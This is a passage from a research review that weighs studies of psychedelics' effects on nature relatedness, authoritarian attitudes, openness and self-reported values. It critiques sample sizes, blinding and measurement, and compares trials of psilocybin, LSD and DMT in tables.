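Participants' scores for closeness to nature may have had little room to rise, because their average at the outset was well above the 3.00 to 3.34 typical of Canadian students. People who had taken psychedelics more than 100 times already averaged 4.45, against 3.52 for those who had never tried one. The effect could therefore be larger in the general population, but it could also be smaller if people who seek out psychedelics are unusually ready to feel close to nature.

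After two years, the average nature relatedness score had reached 4.38, but only 64 people were still responding. Nearly three-quarters of them had taken a psychedelic again, and people who had grown closer to nature may have been more willing to reply. Kettner and colleagues also note that nature relatedness tends to be higher in older people.

People who reported more ego dissolution tended to show larger increases, while frightening experiences and vivid visual effects made no clear difference. The team could not separate the effect of ego dissolution from that of mystical-type experience (a feeling of unity, sacredness and insight during the trip), because people who scored high on one nearly always scored high on the other.

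Surroundings may also matter. Among people who started with average or below-average nature relatedness, those who felt that natural surroundings had influenced their trip tended to show larger increases (r = 0.36). When the team accounted for the other features of the trip, this link was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.058). Time in nature can raise nature relatedness without any drug, so it may account for part of the small average rise. The study had no sober comparison group in the same surroundings to test this.

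No randomised trial appears to have reported nature relatedness. The closest is a small study by Timmermann, Zeifman and colleagues (2024), *Effects of DMT on mental health outcomes in healthy volunteers*. Thirteen people with previous psychedelic experience received an injection of salt water as a placebo and, on a later occasion, DMT. Their nature relatedness a week after DMT did not differ significantly from their score a week after the placebo. Everyone had the placebo first, so the order was not random, and 13 people are too few to detect a rise as small as the one in the online study. In a second group of 17, nature relatedness rose after DMT, but the change was not significant once the team corrected for the number of outcomes tested. Both groups received the drug during brain-recording experiments rather than in a natural setting.

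### Feeling close to nature and acting for it

Caring about nature also means giving it weight in choices and acting for it, and the evidence on this is self-reported. Kettner and colleagues describe a survey of 150 past users who all said that psychedelics had brought them closer to nature. Two-thirds reported more concern for the environment, more than half said they now behaved in greener ways, and 16 per cent said they had moved into more environmentally minded work. The review *Self-transcendent experiences as promoters of ecological wellbeing* cites studies linking psychedelic use to recycling and trying to save water. In *Exploring self-reported health behavior change following naturalistic psychedelic use*, past users often listed spending more time in nature among their most important changes.

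These answers depend on memory, and respondents may want to present their drug use in a good light. Tsupari and Hupli (2025), in *From Science to Pleasure*, interviewed 40 Finnish users and studied how they justified taking psychedelics, which are illegal in Finland. One justification was a stronger connection with nature. The interviewees may well have been sincere, but wanting to justify their drug use could have made them more likely to remember coming to feel closer to nature.

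No study seems to have checked whether people's behaviour changes, for example by comparing their electricity bills or donations to conservation charities before and after a psychedelic experience. A change in nature relatedness cannot substitute for such a measurement. Someone who gives the top answer to every statement on the scale after a ceremony may still drive and fly as much as before. Wanting a remote wilderness holiday even raises the score, though such a holiday could well involve a long flight.

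### Three further studies of authoritarianism

In a later and much better test of the fall in authoritarianism, Simonsson, Lyons and colleagues (2026, *Effects of psychedelic use on authoritarian attitudes revisited*) analysed three datasets collected with the same five statements and found no significant change in any of them.

Their first study followed people who were planning to take a psychedelic anyway, and seems to draw on the same online survey as the nature study by Kettner and colleagues. Of the 629 people who answered beforehand, 269 replied two weeks after the experience and 180 after four weeks. Only 9 per cent of those who replied at two weeks were new to psychedelics.

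The second involved 28 healthy volunteers who had never taken a psychedelic. *Human brain changes after first psilocybin use* (Lyons, Spriggs and colleagues, 2026) describes the research they took part in. Each volunteer took 1 mg of psilocybin, which is too little to cause a trip, and then 25 mg four weeks later. To keep expectations similar for the two sessions, the researchers told them that they would receive psilocybin both times, at some dose up to 25 mg. Volunteers answered the political questions at the start, and two and four weeks after each dose. The team could therefore compare each person's change after the full dose with their change after the tiny one. But everyone took the doses in the same order, so the drug's effects could be mixed up with those of time or growing familiarity with the questions. The volunteers could also probably tell when they had received the full dose.

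The third study was the randomised trial of psilocybin against the antidepressant escitalopram, in 59 patients with depression.

The table sets the 2018 averages beside the new ones. Higher scores mean more authoritarian attitudes.

| Study | Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyons and Carhart-Harris | 7 patients given psilocybin | 2.89 | 2.43 (1 week) |
| Lyons and Carhart-Harris | 7 untreated people | 2.40 | 2.31 (1 week) |
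| Simonsson and colleagues, study 1 | 269 people taking psychedelics on their own initiative | 1.87 | 1.79 (2 weeks) |
| Simonsson and colleagues, study 2 | Volunteers after 1 mg psilocybin | 2.11 | 2.22 (2 weeks) |
| Simonsson and colleagues, study 2 | The same volunteers after 25 mg | 2.09 | 1.92 (2 weeks) |
| Simonsson and colleagues, study 3 | 30 patients given psilocybin | 2.24 | 2.21 (6 weeks from the start) |
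| Simonsson and colleagues, study 3 | 29 patients given escitalopram | 2.18 | 2.12 (6 weeks from the start) |

A null result is weaker evidence if the study could have missed a large effect. In the randomised trial, which is the most informative of these studies, authoritarianism scores fell by 0.03 points with psilocybin and 0.06 with escitalopram. The published figures imply that psilocybin might have lowered scores by up to about 0.2 points more than escitalopram did, but probably not by more. An effect as large as the 0.46-point fall reported in 2018 is therefore very unlikely in patients like these.

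The online study also makes a large effect unlikely, since its 95 per cent confidence interval at two weeks runs from a rise of 0.02 points to a fall of 0.09. In the study of healthy volunteers, scores were somewhat lower after the full dose, and the interval extends to a fall of 0.43 points, so this study alone can't rule out an effect nearly as large as the one in 2018.

The online data are not precise enough to show that psychedelics bring people closer to nature without changing their political attitudes. Nature relatedness rose by about 0.14 standard deviations, and the confidence interval for the change in authoritarianism just includes an equally small fall.

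Simonsson and colleagues suggest that a floor effect may have hidden a change. The lowest possible score is 1, so someone who already strongly disagrees with all five statements cannot score any lower. This could matter in the online study, where the average began at 1.87. It explains the trial less convincingly, because the psilocybin patients started at an average of 2.24 and could have dropped by more than a point. Still, the 2018 patients were more authoritarian after treatment than the trial patients were before it, so the drug could have an effect on strongly authoritarian people that none of these studies could detect.

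The questionnaire may also have hidden a change in attitudes. Cronbach's alpha, which usually falls between 0 and 1, measures how consistently people answer the statements in a questionnaire, and researchers generally look for at least 0.7. Here it ranged from 0.62 to 0.70 at the start of the three studies, so the five statements may be measuring partly different things. If a patient became more tolerant of protest but remained just as keen on long prison sentences, his average score would hardly change. However, the scores were fairly stable over time. In the randomised trial, the published figures imply a correlation of about 0.86 between patients' scores at the start and six weeks later, so random fluctuation is unlikely to have hidden a large change.

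Lyons and Carhart-Harris, who wrote the 2018 paper, also worked on the 2026 one. They had warned from the start that seven patients could not establish a causal effect. They and their co-authors now describe the evidence as limited and inconsistent, and are not convinced that psychedelics reliably shift authoritarian attitudes in one direction. They leave open whether psychedelics affect other political attitudes, such as feelings towards opponents, or affect authoritarianism only in certain circumstances.

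### Psychedelics as amplifiers of surrounding politics

Pace and Devenot argue that psychedelics are "politically pluripotent", meaning that a trip can shift someone's politics in any direction, depending on the person's outlook and surroundings. On this view, LSD seemed to make people left-wing in the 1960s because many of them took it among left-wing people.

Pace and Devenot support the argument with examples of right-wing users. Ernst Jünger, a German army officer and writer who worked as a censor for the Nazis in occupied Paris, took LSD with Albert Hofmann, the chemist who discovered its effects. The Italian fascist philosopher Julius Evola also experimented with drugs. More recently, members of the Base, an international neo-Nazi group, took LSD together in a ritual that involved beheading a stolen ram. The anthropologist Nicolas Langlitz, whom Pace and Devenot quote, recalls that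 the classmate who gave him his first LSD later represented the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland in a state parliament.

*Moral Psychopharmacology Needs Moral Inquiry* describes Huichol youths in Mexico taking peyote to become full members of their own society, which is nearly the opposite of what American hippies wanted from the same drug. It also cites anthropologists' accounts of Amazonian societies that used psychedelics in rituals to prepare for violent conflict with other groups. *Henri Michaux's program for the psychedelic humanities* traces doubts about a progressive effect back to the 1970s.

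Cases like these refute the idea that psychedelics always make people liberal, but they don't show that the drugs amplify anything. Jünger was on the right long before he took LSD, so his case is just as compatible with LSD having no effect on his politics. Some followers of any ideology will have taken psychedelics, even if the drugs don't affect political views.

The null results of 2026 don't rule out an effect on authoritarianism, because the average could stay the same if psilocybin made some patients much more authoritarian and others much less so. Changes should then vary more between patients after psilocybin than after escitalopram. They did vary slightly more, with a standard deviation of 0.44 points against 0.37, but chance could easily produce that difference in groups of about 30. If all the patients had been in similarly liberal surroundings, amplification should have lowered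 the average, which hardly changed. Simonsson and colleagues collected no information about the staff's political views or what patients were reading and watching, so they could not test this.

The amplifier view would change step 3 of the argument about knowing and caring. If the same dose makes one person more tolerant and another more hostile to outsiders, the drug alone does not determine how values change, and the single cause in that step becomes a combination of drug and surroundings. LSD seems to make people more suggestible, which is some reason to take this view seriously.

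It would also mean that closeness to nature and tolerance need not go together. Pace and Devenot discuss eco-fascism, whose followers blame immigration and overpopulation for environmental damage and want to protect nature for white people. Someone who took psilocybin among eco-fascists might come away feeling more connected to the forest and more willing to keep other people out of it, which would raise both her nature relatedness and her authoritarianism. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to take a drug or placebo and to receive different political material in the days around the session, then checking whether the material changes attitudes more in those who took the drug.

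## Changes in openness and personal values

Psychedelics might make people readier to change their minds, even if their surroundings decide which way their views shift. The personality trait of openness is an approximate measure of that readiness. MacLean, Johnson and Griffiths (2011), in *Mystical experiences occasioned by the hallucinogen psilocybin*, reported that openness rose after one high dose of psilocybin and stayed higher for over a year in some people. Later studies with comparison groups have found a smaller difference or none. Many participants say that their values have changed, but tests before and after the drug mostly fail to confirm it.

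### What openness covers

Psychologists often describe personality with five broad traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to feel anxious, moody or insecure). MacLean and colleagues used the revised NEO Personality Inventory, a questionnaire of 240 statements that divides each trait into six facets. The facets of openness are fantasy, aesthetics, feelings, ideas, values and actions. People who score high on openness tend to have an active imagination, notice patterns in art and nature, feel a wide range of emotions, enjoy abstract theories and like taking up new hobbies.

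The values facet covers readiness to re-examine social, political and religious values. One of its statements is "I consider myself broad-minded and tolerant of other people's lifestyles". The facet does not measure which values a person holds. Suppose two women begin to question their upbringing. One leaves the family church and campaigns for animal rights, while the other, who was raised by atheists, becomes a Catholic. Their scores could rise equally, even though their new beliefs and values differ.

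MacLean and colleagues describe personality traits as relatively enduring styles of thinking, feeling and acting, so openness is a disposition rather than a belief or a value. The boundary is a little blurred, because someone who enjoys abstract ideas already cares about them to some extent. *Personality change in a trial of psilocybin therapy v. escitalopram treatment* (Weiss, Ginige and colleagues, 2023) also treats the values facet of openness as an indicator of liberal as opposed to conservative views. But a rise in openness would give only indirect support to step 2 of the argument, that psychedelics lastingly change what people value, because it might make a later change of belief or value more likely without being either.

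### The first psilocybin result

MacLean and colleagues pooled two double-blind studies from Johns Hopkins University. The 52 people in their analysis had never taken a psychedelic. Each had two to five sessions at least three weeks apart, and took a high dose of psilocybin (30 mg per 70 kg of body weight) in one of them. In the other sessions they took lower doses, an inactive placebo or the stimulant methylphenidate (Ritalin). They completed the personality questionnaire at the start, one to two months after each session and again more than a year later.

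The researchers converted the answers to T scores, which have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 in the general population. One to two months after the high dose, average openness had risen by 2.8 points (p = 0.023), or 0.28 standard deviations. None of the other four traits changed significantly. The rise is small by the usual convention for effect sizes but large for an adult personality trait, since openness normally falls by about one point per decade.

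MacLean and colleagues then compared participants who had a "complete" mystical-type experience during the high-dose session with those who did not. Thirty people had one, meaning that they scored at least 60 per cent on each of six scales, including unity, sacredness and a sense of having learned something true. Their openness rose by 5.7 points, while the other 22 people's fell by 1.2, a significant difference (p = 0.004). About 16 months after the high dose, the 30 were still 4.2 points above their starting level, and the other 22 were back at theirs.

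The mystical-type experience may not have caused the lasting change, because participants were not randomly assigned to have one. The two groups started with similar openness but may have differed in other ways, such as how readily they describe things in superlatives. A person inclined to call her trip the most sacred event of her life may also be inclined to strongly agree, on a later questionnaire, that she is imaginative.

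The long-term result is also weaker than it looks. For the final follow-up, MacLean and colleagues tested each group's change separately and reported no direct comparison. The rise among the 30 was borderline (p = 0.050). If the other group's scores varied about as much as they had at the earlier test, a direct comparison would have given a p-value of roughly 0.08. The blog post *Does psilocybin cause changes in personality?* points out that everyone had taken psilocybin by then, so no untreated group remained for comparison.

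That post mainly criticizes a different comparison, which MacLean and colleagues used to check the effect of the high dose. Thirty participants had received a placebo, methylphenidate or a very low dose of psilocybin in their first session, and their openness did not change significantly afterwards. As with the belief scores in the escitalopram trial, a significant change in one analysis and a non-significant change in another do not establish that the changes differ, and here the second analysis also had fewer people. The post proposes comparing people who had psilocybin in their first session with those who didn't. The published figures suggest that openness changed by only about one point in the control analysis, in an unknown direction. That is probably less than the 2.8-point rise after the high dose, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

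The volunteers were also unusual. Their average initial openness was about 64, higher than that of more than 90 per cent of the population, and 90 per cent of them regularly took part in religious services, prayer, meditation or similar activities. They may have been becoming more open anyway. On the other hand, according to the blog post, people who simply expected psilocybin to improve them should have reported improvements in other traits too. Expectations about open-mindedness in particular could still have produced the result. *Effects of Ayahuasca on Personality*, which reviews the earlier trials, reports that the larger of the two studies found no significant change in openness when analysed alone.

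### Later tests of openness

The results for LSD are mixed. Volkmann, Seitz and colleagues (2026), in *Personality changes following first-time psychedelic use in college students in Germany*, list a study by Lebedev and colleagues (2016) among the trials linking psychedelics to higher openness. In that study, brain activity under LSD predicted later personality change. The review *Sustained effects of single doses of classical psychedelics in humans* describes a controlled study that followed 16 healthy people for 12 months and found no change in personality. This appears to be the study Schmid and Liechti published in 2018. Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues report that participants in Schmid and Liechti's study who had felt more blissful unity on LSD tended to report larger gains in life satisfaction a year later. A group of 16 is too small to rule out a modest rise in openness, but the study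 is an early hint that people may report lasting benefits without a visible change in their personality scores.

The review also mentions a ten-year follow-up of 247 people who had taken LSD. Positive personality changes appeared only in the 23 per cent who used the drug again. Repeated use might have changed them, or people who were already changing might have been more interested in taking it again.

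The link between mystical-type experience and openness has not been replicated consistently either. In the open-label depression trial reported in *Effects of psilocybin therapy on personality structure*, patients' ratings of unity, bliss and spiritual experience did not correlate with changes in openness, though spiritual experience did correlate with increased extraversion. Weiss and colleagues note that only the values and actions facets of openness rose in that trial, whereas in the Johns Hopkins analysis actions was the only facet that did not follow the general pattern. Both studies found a change in the values facet, but the depression trial had no comparison group.

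Weiss and colleagues analysed personality in the randomised trial comparing psilocybin with the antidepressant escitalopram. They had predicted that openness would rise more with psilocybin. After six weeks, it had risen by 0.23 points in the psilocybin group and 0.28 in the escitalopram group, on a scale from 1 to 5. Neither group showed a significant change in openness at the six-month follow-up.

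Antidepressants of this type are not known to raise openness, and Weiss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 81 studies that found no such effect after correcting for small-study bias. They suspect that the 11 sessions of psychological support both groups received raised openness in the antidepressant group, which they say makes it less certain what raised it in the psilocybin group. Recovery from depression might also have contributed.

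The trial was small, so psilocybin could still have had some effect of its own. Absorption, a tendency to become deeply immersed in imagination or in things like a sunset or film, rose by 0.32 points with psilocybin and 0.09 with escitalopram. The difference hints at such an effect (p = 0.037), but it did not meet the stricter threshold of 0.01 that the researchers had set for outcomes they had made no prediction about.

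To test for changes outside the clinic, Volkmann and colleagues surveyed students in Berlin twice, a year apart. They compared 102 who had tried LSD, psilocybin or DMT for the first time between the surveys with 1,066 who had never taken any of them. Openness rose by 0.20 standard deviations more among the new users than among the non-users. After adjustment for age, sex, income, psychiatric diagnosis and the number of substances already tried, the difference was 0.19, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.38. Conscientiousness fell by a similar amount relative to non-users. Neither result was significant after the team corrected for testing five traits.

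Students who first tried a psychedelic during the study often tried other drugs too. They had typically tried three substances at the start and six by the end, while the typical non-user stayed at two. Volkmann and colleagues therefore also compared these new users with 24 students who had started using another illegal drug but no psychedelic. The difference in openness shrank to 0.08 standard deviations, but with so few people the confidence interval runs from −0.45 to 0.61, so the comparison can't show whether psychedelics have a specific effect. The survey also did not record when in the year students took the drug, and some may have become more open first and tried a psychedelic as a result.

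The most direct test in healthy people is a placebo-controlled trial of 89 volunteers by Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues. None of the Big Five traits differed from placebo at day 8 or day 85. At day 85, openness had changed by 0.43 points more in the 25 mg group than in the placebo group (confidence interval −1.28 to 2.13). A standard deviation on this questionnaire is usually around 6 points, so the rise that MacLean and colleagues reported would be about 1.7 points, which is within that interval.

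Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues suggest that the null result might reflect the volunteers' previous drug use, since 37 per cent had taken psilocybin before. The volunteers also began with well above average openness, but so did participants in the earlier studies that found a rise.

Volkmann and colleagues do cite a recent positive result, a double-blind, placebo-controlled trial by Pagni and colleagues (2025) that reported several personality changes in patients with alcohol use disorder. Overall, the evidence is compatible with a small average rise in openness, perhaps 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations, but also with no rise beyond what therapy or a change in lifestyle would bring.

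### Values after psilocybin

Openness leaves out most of what people mean by personal values, such as how much they care about other people, money or a spiritual life. MacLean and colleagues mention a survey in which users of psychedelics rated spirituality, concern for others and the environment as more important than users of other illegal drugs did, but people with those priorities may be more drawn to psychedelics. The trial by Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues is much more informative because it randomized who received psilocybin.

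Volunteers in that trial rated changes in 50 attitudes and values on the Life Changes Inventory, which runs from −2 to +2. The table shows average ratings at day 85. An asterisk marks a significant difference from placebo.

| What people rated | Placebo | 10 mg | 25 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appreciation of life | 0.16 | 0.78* | 0.67* |
| Self-acceptance | 0.10 | 0.61* | 0.62* |
| Concern for others | 0.15 | 0.53* | 0.66* |
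| Spirituality | 0.13 | 0.53* | 0.50* |
| Search for meaning and purpose | 0.12 | 0.51* | 0.47* |
| Concern with social and planetary values | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Appreciation of death | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Religiousness | 0.03 | −0.04 | 0.00 |
| Concern with worldly achievement | 0.01 | −0.24* | −0.09 |

The reported changes are moderate. The average answer about concern for others in the 25 mg group was 0.66, which is what would result if about two-thirds of the answers were +1 and the rest were 0. People reported becoming more spiritual but not more religious, and hardly more concerned about society or the planet.

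No rating differed significantly between the two psilocybin groups, and only the lower-dose group (10 mg) reported significantly less concern with worldly achievement than the placebo group. A 10 mg dose may be enough to produce the full effect. But the same pattern would appear if the ratings depended mainly on participants knowing they had taken psilocybin, as most in both groups probably did.

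A few hours after the dose, Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues also asked participants about oceanic boundlessness, a blissful sense of unity that overlaps with mystical-type experience. Among the 60 people who took psilocybin, those who reported more of it tended to report more overall change in their values at day 8 (r = 0.51) and day 85 (r = 0.31). Their analysis suggests that oceanic boundlessness accounts for part of the difference between psilocybin and placebo. However, all these scores are self-reported, and someone who gives high ratings on one scale may well do so on another. The team found no such correlations in the placebo group, but its members reported so little change that a correlation would have been hard to detect.

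Two other questionnaires in the same trial, however, showed no significant difference between the groups. Volunteers completed the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire and a scale of social responsibility before and after the dose, so researchers could calculate the change instead of asking people to judge it. Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues say that this result calls into question whether the Life Changes Inventory is a valid measure of change. The inventory was designed for people who have had near-death experiences and has not been validated for psychedelics.

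People's own judgement of how much they have changed can differ from the change measured by asking them the same questions on two occasions. After psilocybin, these volunteers thought their concern for others had increased, but their measured empathy and sense of social responsibility did not increase compared with placebo.

### A similar gap in the 1960s

In *Long lasting effects of LSD on normals*, McGlothlin, Cohen and McGlothlin (1967) used a controlled experiment to test common claims about LSD, including that it makes people less anxious, less materialistic and more tolerant. They examined both perceived and measured change. *Long-Lasting Effects of LSD* (McGlothlin, 1969) describes the same experiment in detail.

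The participants were 72 male graduate students who had volunteered for a paid experiment without being told what it was about. After an interview that mentioned LSD, the team divided them into three groups of 24, matched on factors such as their attitude to the drug, experience with marijuana and susceptibility to hypnosis. One group took 200 micrograms of LSD, a strong dose, another took 25 micrograms of LSD, and the third took 20 mg of amphetamine, a stimulant. Each student was due to have three sessions, and took a large set of psychological tests beforehand, two weeks after the third session and again after six months.

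Seven students in the 200-microgram group stopped early, three because of frightening anxiety and one because he developed a prolonged reaction with grandiose and paranoid ideas. They still took part in the later tests, so the results are not limited to people who enjoyed the drug.

At six months, the students ticked any lasting changes they attributed to their drug experiences. They also compared their cultural activities in the nine months since the first session with those before it. The table gives the percentage of each group that reported each change.

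| Reported change | Amphetamine | 25 µg LSD | 200 µg LSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better understanding of self and others | 17 | 0 | 50 |
| More tolerance of opposing viewpoints | 13 | 9 | 33 |
| Less materialistic outlook | 4 | 0 | 29 |
| Less competitive | 4 | 0 | 17 |
| Greater appreciation of music | 9 | 4 | 62 |
| Greater appreciation of art | 4 | 0 | 46 |
| Bought more records | 13 | 4 | 42 |
| Went to more musical events | 9 | 9 | 42 |
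| Spent more time in museums | 26 | 22 | 50 |

The tests of attitudes and values showed much less change. Dogmatism scores, drawn from several existing questionnaires about authoritarian and closed-minded attitudes, rose slightly in the 200-microgram group compared with the others, but not significantly. A fall would have matched the students' reports of greater tolerance. Dogmatism mattered to the project because McGlothlin (1962), in *Long-Lasting Effects of LSD on Certain Attitudes in Normals*, had proposed that such an experiment should concentrate on closed-mindedness. The tests also showed no sign that the students would punish wrongdoing less severely.

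One test came closer to measuring values directly. Students rated descriptions of different ways to live, and the researchers scored how much they preferred contemplation and quiet receptivity to group action and practical progress. Two weeks after the last session, this preference had clearly risen in the 200-microgram group compared with the others. Most of the difference had gone by six months, a decline that a two-week follow-up alone would have missed.

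Two of the seven attitude and value tests showed a significant difference at six months. Students in the 200-microgram group became less inclined to present themselves in an unrealistically favourable light, and they suggested more constructive responses to cartoons of frustrating situations. However, McGlothlin used one-tailed tests, and the cartoon result would not have been significant on a two-tailed test. He gave the students 22 tests in all, many with several scores, and concedes that the significant results could largely be due to chance. MacLean and colleagues describe the experiment as finding no significant changes on its measures of personality, aesthetic sensitivity and creativity at six months, which is a fair summary overall but leaves out these two results.

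In a smaller pilot study by the same team, fifteen people took a single dose of LSD, and some of their scores for anxiety and attitudes changed significantly within a week. The larger experiment included two of the pilot's anxiety tests, but scores on neither changed significantly. The early finding on authoritarianism after psilocybin was also not replicated half a century later.

### Why people may report changes that tests miss

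Most volunteers can tell when they have taken psilocybin, so the drug's reputation could explain some of the gap. On the Life Changes Inventory, volunteers report how their values have changed since the experience. Someone who took the placebo and noticed nothing had no such experience, and would naturally answer "no change". The wording could therefore produce a difference between the groups even if nobody's values changed.

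The same volunteers also knew what they had taken when they completed the empathy questionnaire for the second time, so their expectations could have influenced their answers. But to show an increase on that scale, they had to give higher answers than before. Expectations can more easily influence the Life Changes Inventory, because it asks about change directly.

The 1960s experiment suggests that reputation is not the whole explanation. Only 14 per cent of the 155 students interviewed for it hoped for some lasting gain from LSD, and the researchers never mentioned possible changes in personality. Yet six months later, half of those who took the full dose said that they understood themselves and others better. However, claims about LSD were spreading widely at the time, and the students' list of possible changes closely matched them. Most students in the other groups believed that they had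 not taken LSD, so the comparison has the same problem with blinding as modern trials.

*The phenomenology of psilocybin* (Metastasio, Prevete and colleagues, 2025) shows how little can be learned from personal accounts alone. All ten interviewees reported more empathy and lasting insights into their lives and values. But the researchers had advertised for people with a meaningful psilocybin experience and had no record of what anyone had been like before taking the drug.

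People's own sense of how they have changed can, however, be more accurate than the change in their questionnaire scores. Suppose a man rates himself 4 out of 5 for concern about other people. After taking psilocybin, he starts ringing his sister every week and notices how often he used to ignore her. He now has a higher standard for what counts as concern, so he gives himself 4 again. His scores show no change, but he is right that he has become more caring.

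The before-and-after scales may also have measured the wrong things. Researchers in business ethics developed the social responsibility scale that Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues mention, and someone could become kinder to her friends without changing her views on how companies should behave. Empathy is closer to concern for others, but a person can easily share other people's feelings and still do little to help them. Small trials could also miss a real but modest change in empathy, because with about 30 people in each group, they will usually detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more.

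These problems leave modest support for step 2. A randomised trial has shown that psilocybin makes people more likely to say they value life, other people and spirituality more, and that they still say so almost three months later. It has not shown that they do value these things more, because a person's judgement that she has changed is itself a belief and may be wrong.

### Evidence from behaviour

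Caring about something involves acting as well as feeling, so behaviour could help to show whether perceived or measured change is more accurate. However, most of the evidence on behaviour is self-reported. Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues cite interviews in which almost half of the patients with depression said that they had made major changes to their diet, smoking, drinking or other habits after psilocybin. These changes may reflect recovery from depression, or a new belief about what is healthy, as much as a change in values.

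Friends and relatives can partly check what participants report about themselves. MacLean and colleagues say that partners, colleagues and friends of participants in one of the Johns Hopkins studies confirmed the positive changes that participants had reported. But these observers may have known about the psilocybin, and a participant who constantly talks about having changed could persuade them. Observers also don't always agree with participants. Weiss and colleagues describe research on ayahuasca ceremonies in which people rated themselves as much more extraverted afterwards, but those who knew them did not report the same change.

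Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues included one test of performance, in which volunteers worked out a hidden rule and adapted when it changed. The psilocybin and placebo groups made about the same number of errors a week after the dose. The test measured flexible thinking, not what the volunteers cared about. McGlothlin measured the electrical conductance of the skin, which rises with emotional arousal. Six months after the last session, students who had taken 200 micrograms of LSD reacted less strongly than comparable controls to two of five stressful tasks. Skin conductance is harder to fake than questionnaire answers, but here it measured reactions to stress rather than values.

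Neither trial tested whether participants became more generous or helpful, for example by giving them money and a chance to donate some of it. The closest evidence is about music and art. The students who took the full dose of LSD reported buying more records and going to more concerts and museums, which are more concrete claims than saying they had become more appreciative. Yet they did not get better at tests that compared their artistic preferences with those of experts. Relative to the other students' drawings, judges also rated theirs lower six months after the drug than before it. If their reports are accurate, these students came to care more about music and art without becoming better judges of art.

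LSD may not have caused this by itself. Music played for most of each session, and the researchers had furnished the room with pictures and art objects. Students on the full dose spent about 80 per cent of the day lying quietly on a couch, compared with about 40 per cent for the others, who spent the rest talking or reading. Some students may have started buying records because they had spent more hours listening to music during the sessions.

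## Whether belief and value change together in the same people

Steps 1 and 2 of the argument concern group averages. After psilocybin, a group's average belief score could shift and its average concern for others could rise without any one person changing in both ways. If knowing and caring are inseparable, the people whose beliefs change most should also tend to be those whose values change most, but hardly any studies have tested this.

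Suppose ten people take psilocybin. A month later, a researcher calculates how many points each person has gained or lost on a belief questionnaire and a value questionnaire. The table shows two possible sets of results for values.

| Person | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in belief | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
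| Change in values, version 1 | 3 | −1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 6 | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| Change in values, version 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 2 |

Both versions contain the same ten value changes, so the average rise is 2 points in both. In version 1, the correlation between belief change and value change is 0. H's values change more than anyone else's although her beliefs stay the same, while B's beliefs change a lot and his value score drops slightly. In version 2, each person's values change exactly as much as their beliefs, so the correlation is 1. Someone who saw only the averages could not tell the two versions apart.

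Changes on the two questionnaires can also be strongly correlated when neither average changes, for example if half the group goes up on both and the other half goes down on both by the same amount.

### Two trials side by side

Few trials have measured both belief and value, and many questionnaires don't fit clearly into either category. In the tables below, belief measures cover what people think is true, value measures cover what matters to them, and mixtures cover both. Traits such as openness are a separate category.

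Three teams have analysed the same 59 patients from the trial of psilocybin against the antidepressant escitalopram. Timmermann and colleagues reported on beliefs, Simonsson and colleagues on authoritarianism, and Weiss and colleagues on personality. The table shows changes after six weeks, in points on scales from 1 to 5 except in the first row.

| Measure | Kind | Psilocybin | Escitalopram | Difference between groups |
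|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-physicalist beliefs | Belief | d = 0.45 | d = 0.20 | p = 0.041 (one-tailed) |
| Authoritarianism | Mixture, mostly value | −0.03 | −0.06 | Not significant (p = 0.739) |
| Openness | Trait | +0.23 | +0.28 | Not significant |
| Agreeableness | Trait | +0.47 | +0.26 | Not significant |
| Extraversion | Trait | +0.38 | +0.20 | Not significant |
| Neuroticism | Trait | −0.63 | −0.38 | Not significant |
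| Absorption | Trait | +0.32 | +0.09 | p = 0.037 (threshold 0.01) |

The shortened belief questionnaire in this trial leaves out the statement that other realms are more important than everyday reality, so it measures belief more purely than the full version. Personality changed in the same direction in both groups. Several changes were larger with psilocybin, but Weiss and colleagues report that no between-group difference exceeded d = 0.20.

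The next table compares 25 mg of psilocybin with placebo in Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues' trial of healthy volunteers at King's College London. Any figures are differences at day 85 with 95 per cent confidence intervals. The personality scores use a different scale from the ratings above them.

| Measure | Kind | What people reported | 25 mg minus placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appreciation of life | Value | How much they had changed | 0.52 (0.24 to 0.80) |
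| Concern for others | Value | How much they had changed | 0.51 (0.25 to 0.77) |
| Search for meaning and purpose | Value | How much they had changed | 0.35 (0.07 to 0.63) |
| Concern with social and planetary values | Value | How much they had changed | 0.13 (−0.06 to 0.32) |
| Spirituality | Mixture | How much they had changed | 0.37 (0.09 to 0.65) |
| Religiousness | Mixture | How much they had changed | 0.03 (−0.19 to 0.24) |
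| Social responsibility | Mixture | Their views, before and after | Not significant |
| Empathy | Trait | Their empathy, before and after | Not significant |
| Openness | Trait | Their personality, before and after | 0.43 (−1.28 to 2.13) |
| Agreeableness | Trait | Their personality, before and after | −0.67 (−2.37 to 1.03) |

Of these, spirituality and religiousness come closest to measuring belief alone, but someone could report becoming more spiritual either because she now believes in a soul or because she now makes time to meditate.

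The escitalopram trial used a good measure of belief but measured values only with a political questionnaire. The King's trial included several value ratings but no belief questionnaire. Neither trial shows lasting changes in both belief and value, even on average.

### Whether beliefs moved without political attitudes

In a dissociation, one capacity or state changes while another stays the same. The escitalopram trial seems to show one, because beliefs about reality shifted and authoritarianism did not, but confirming it requires comparing the two effects directly.

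Comparing the effects on belief and politics requires a common unit, such as the standard deviation of individual changes. In that unit, psilocybin moved patients about 0.46 further from physicalism than escitalopram did, but lowered authoritarianism by about 0.09 less than escitalopram did. The two effects therefore differ by about 0.55. With 59 patients, the standard error of that difference is roughly 0.37 if changes in belief and politics are unrelated, which gives a p-value of about 0.14. If patients who moved further from physicalism also tended to become less authoritarian, with a correlation of 0.5, the p-value would be about 0.03. So even judging whether the average effects differ requires knowing how the individual changes correlate.

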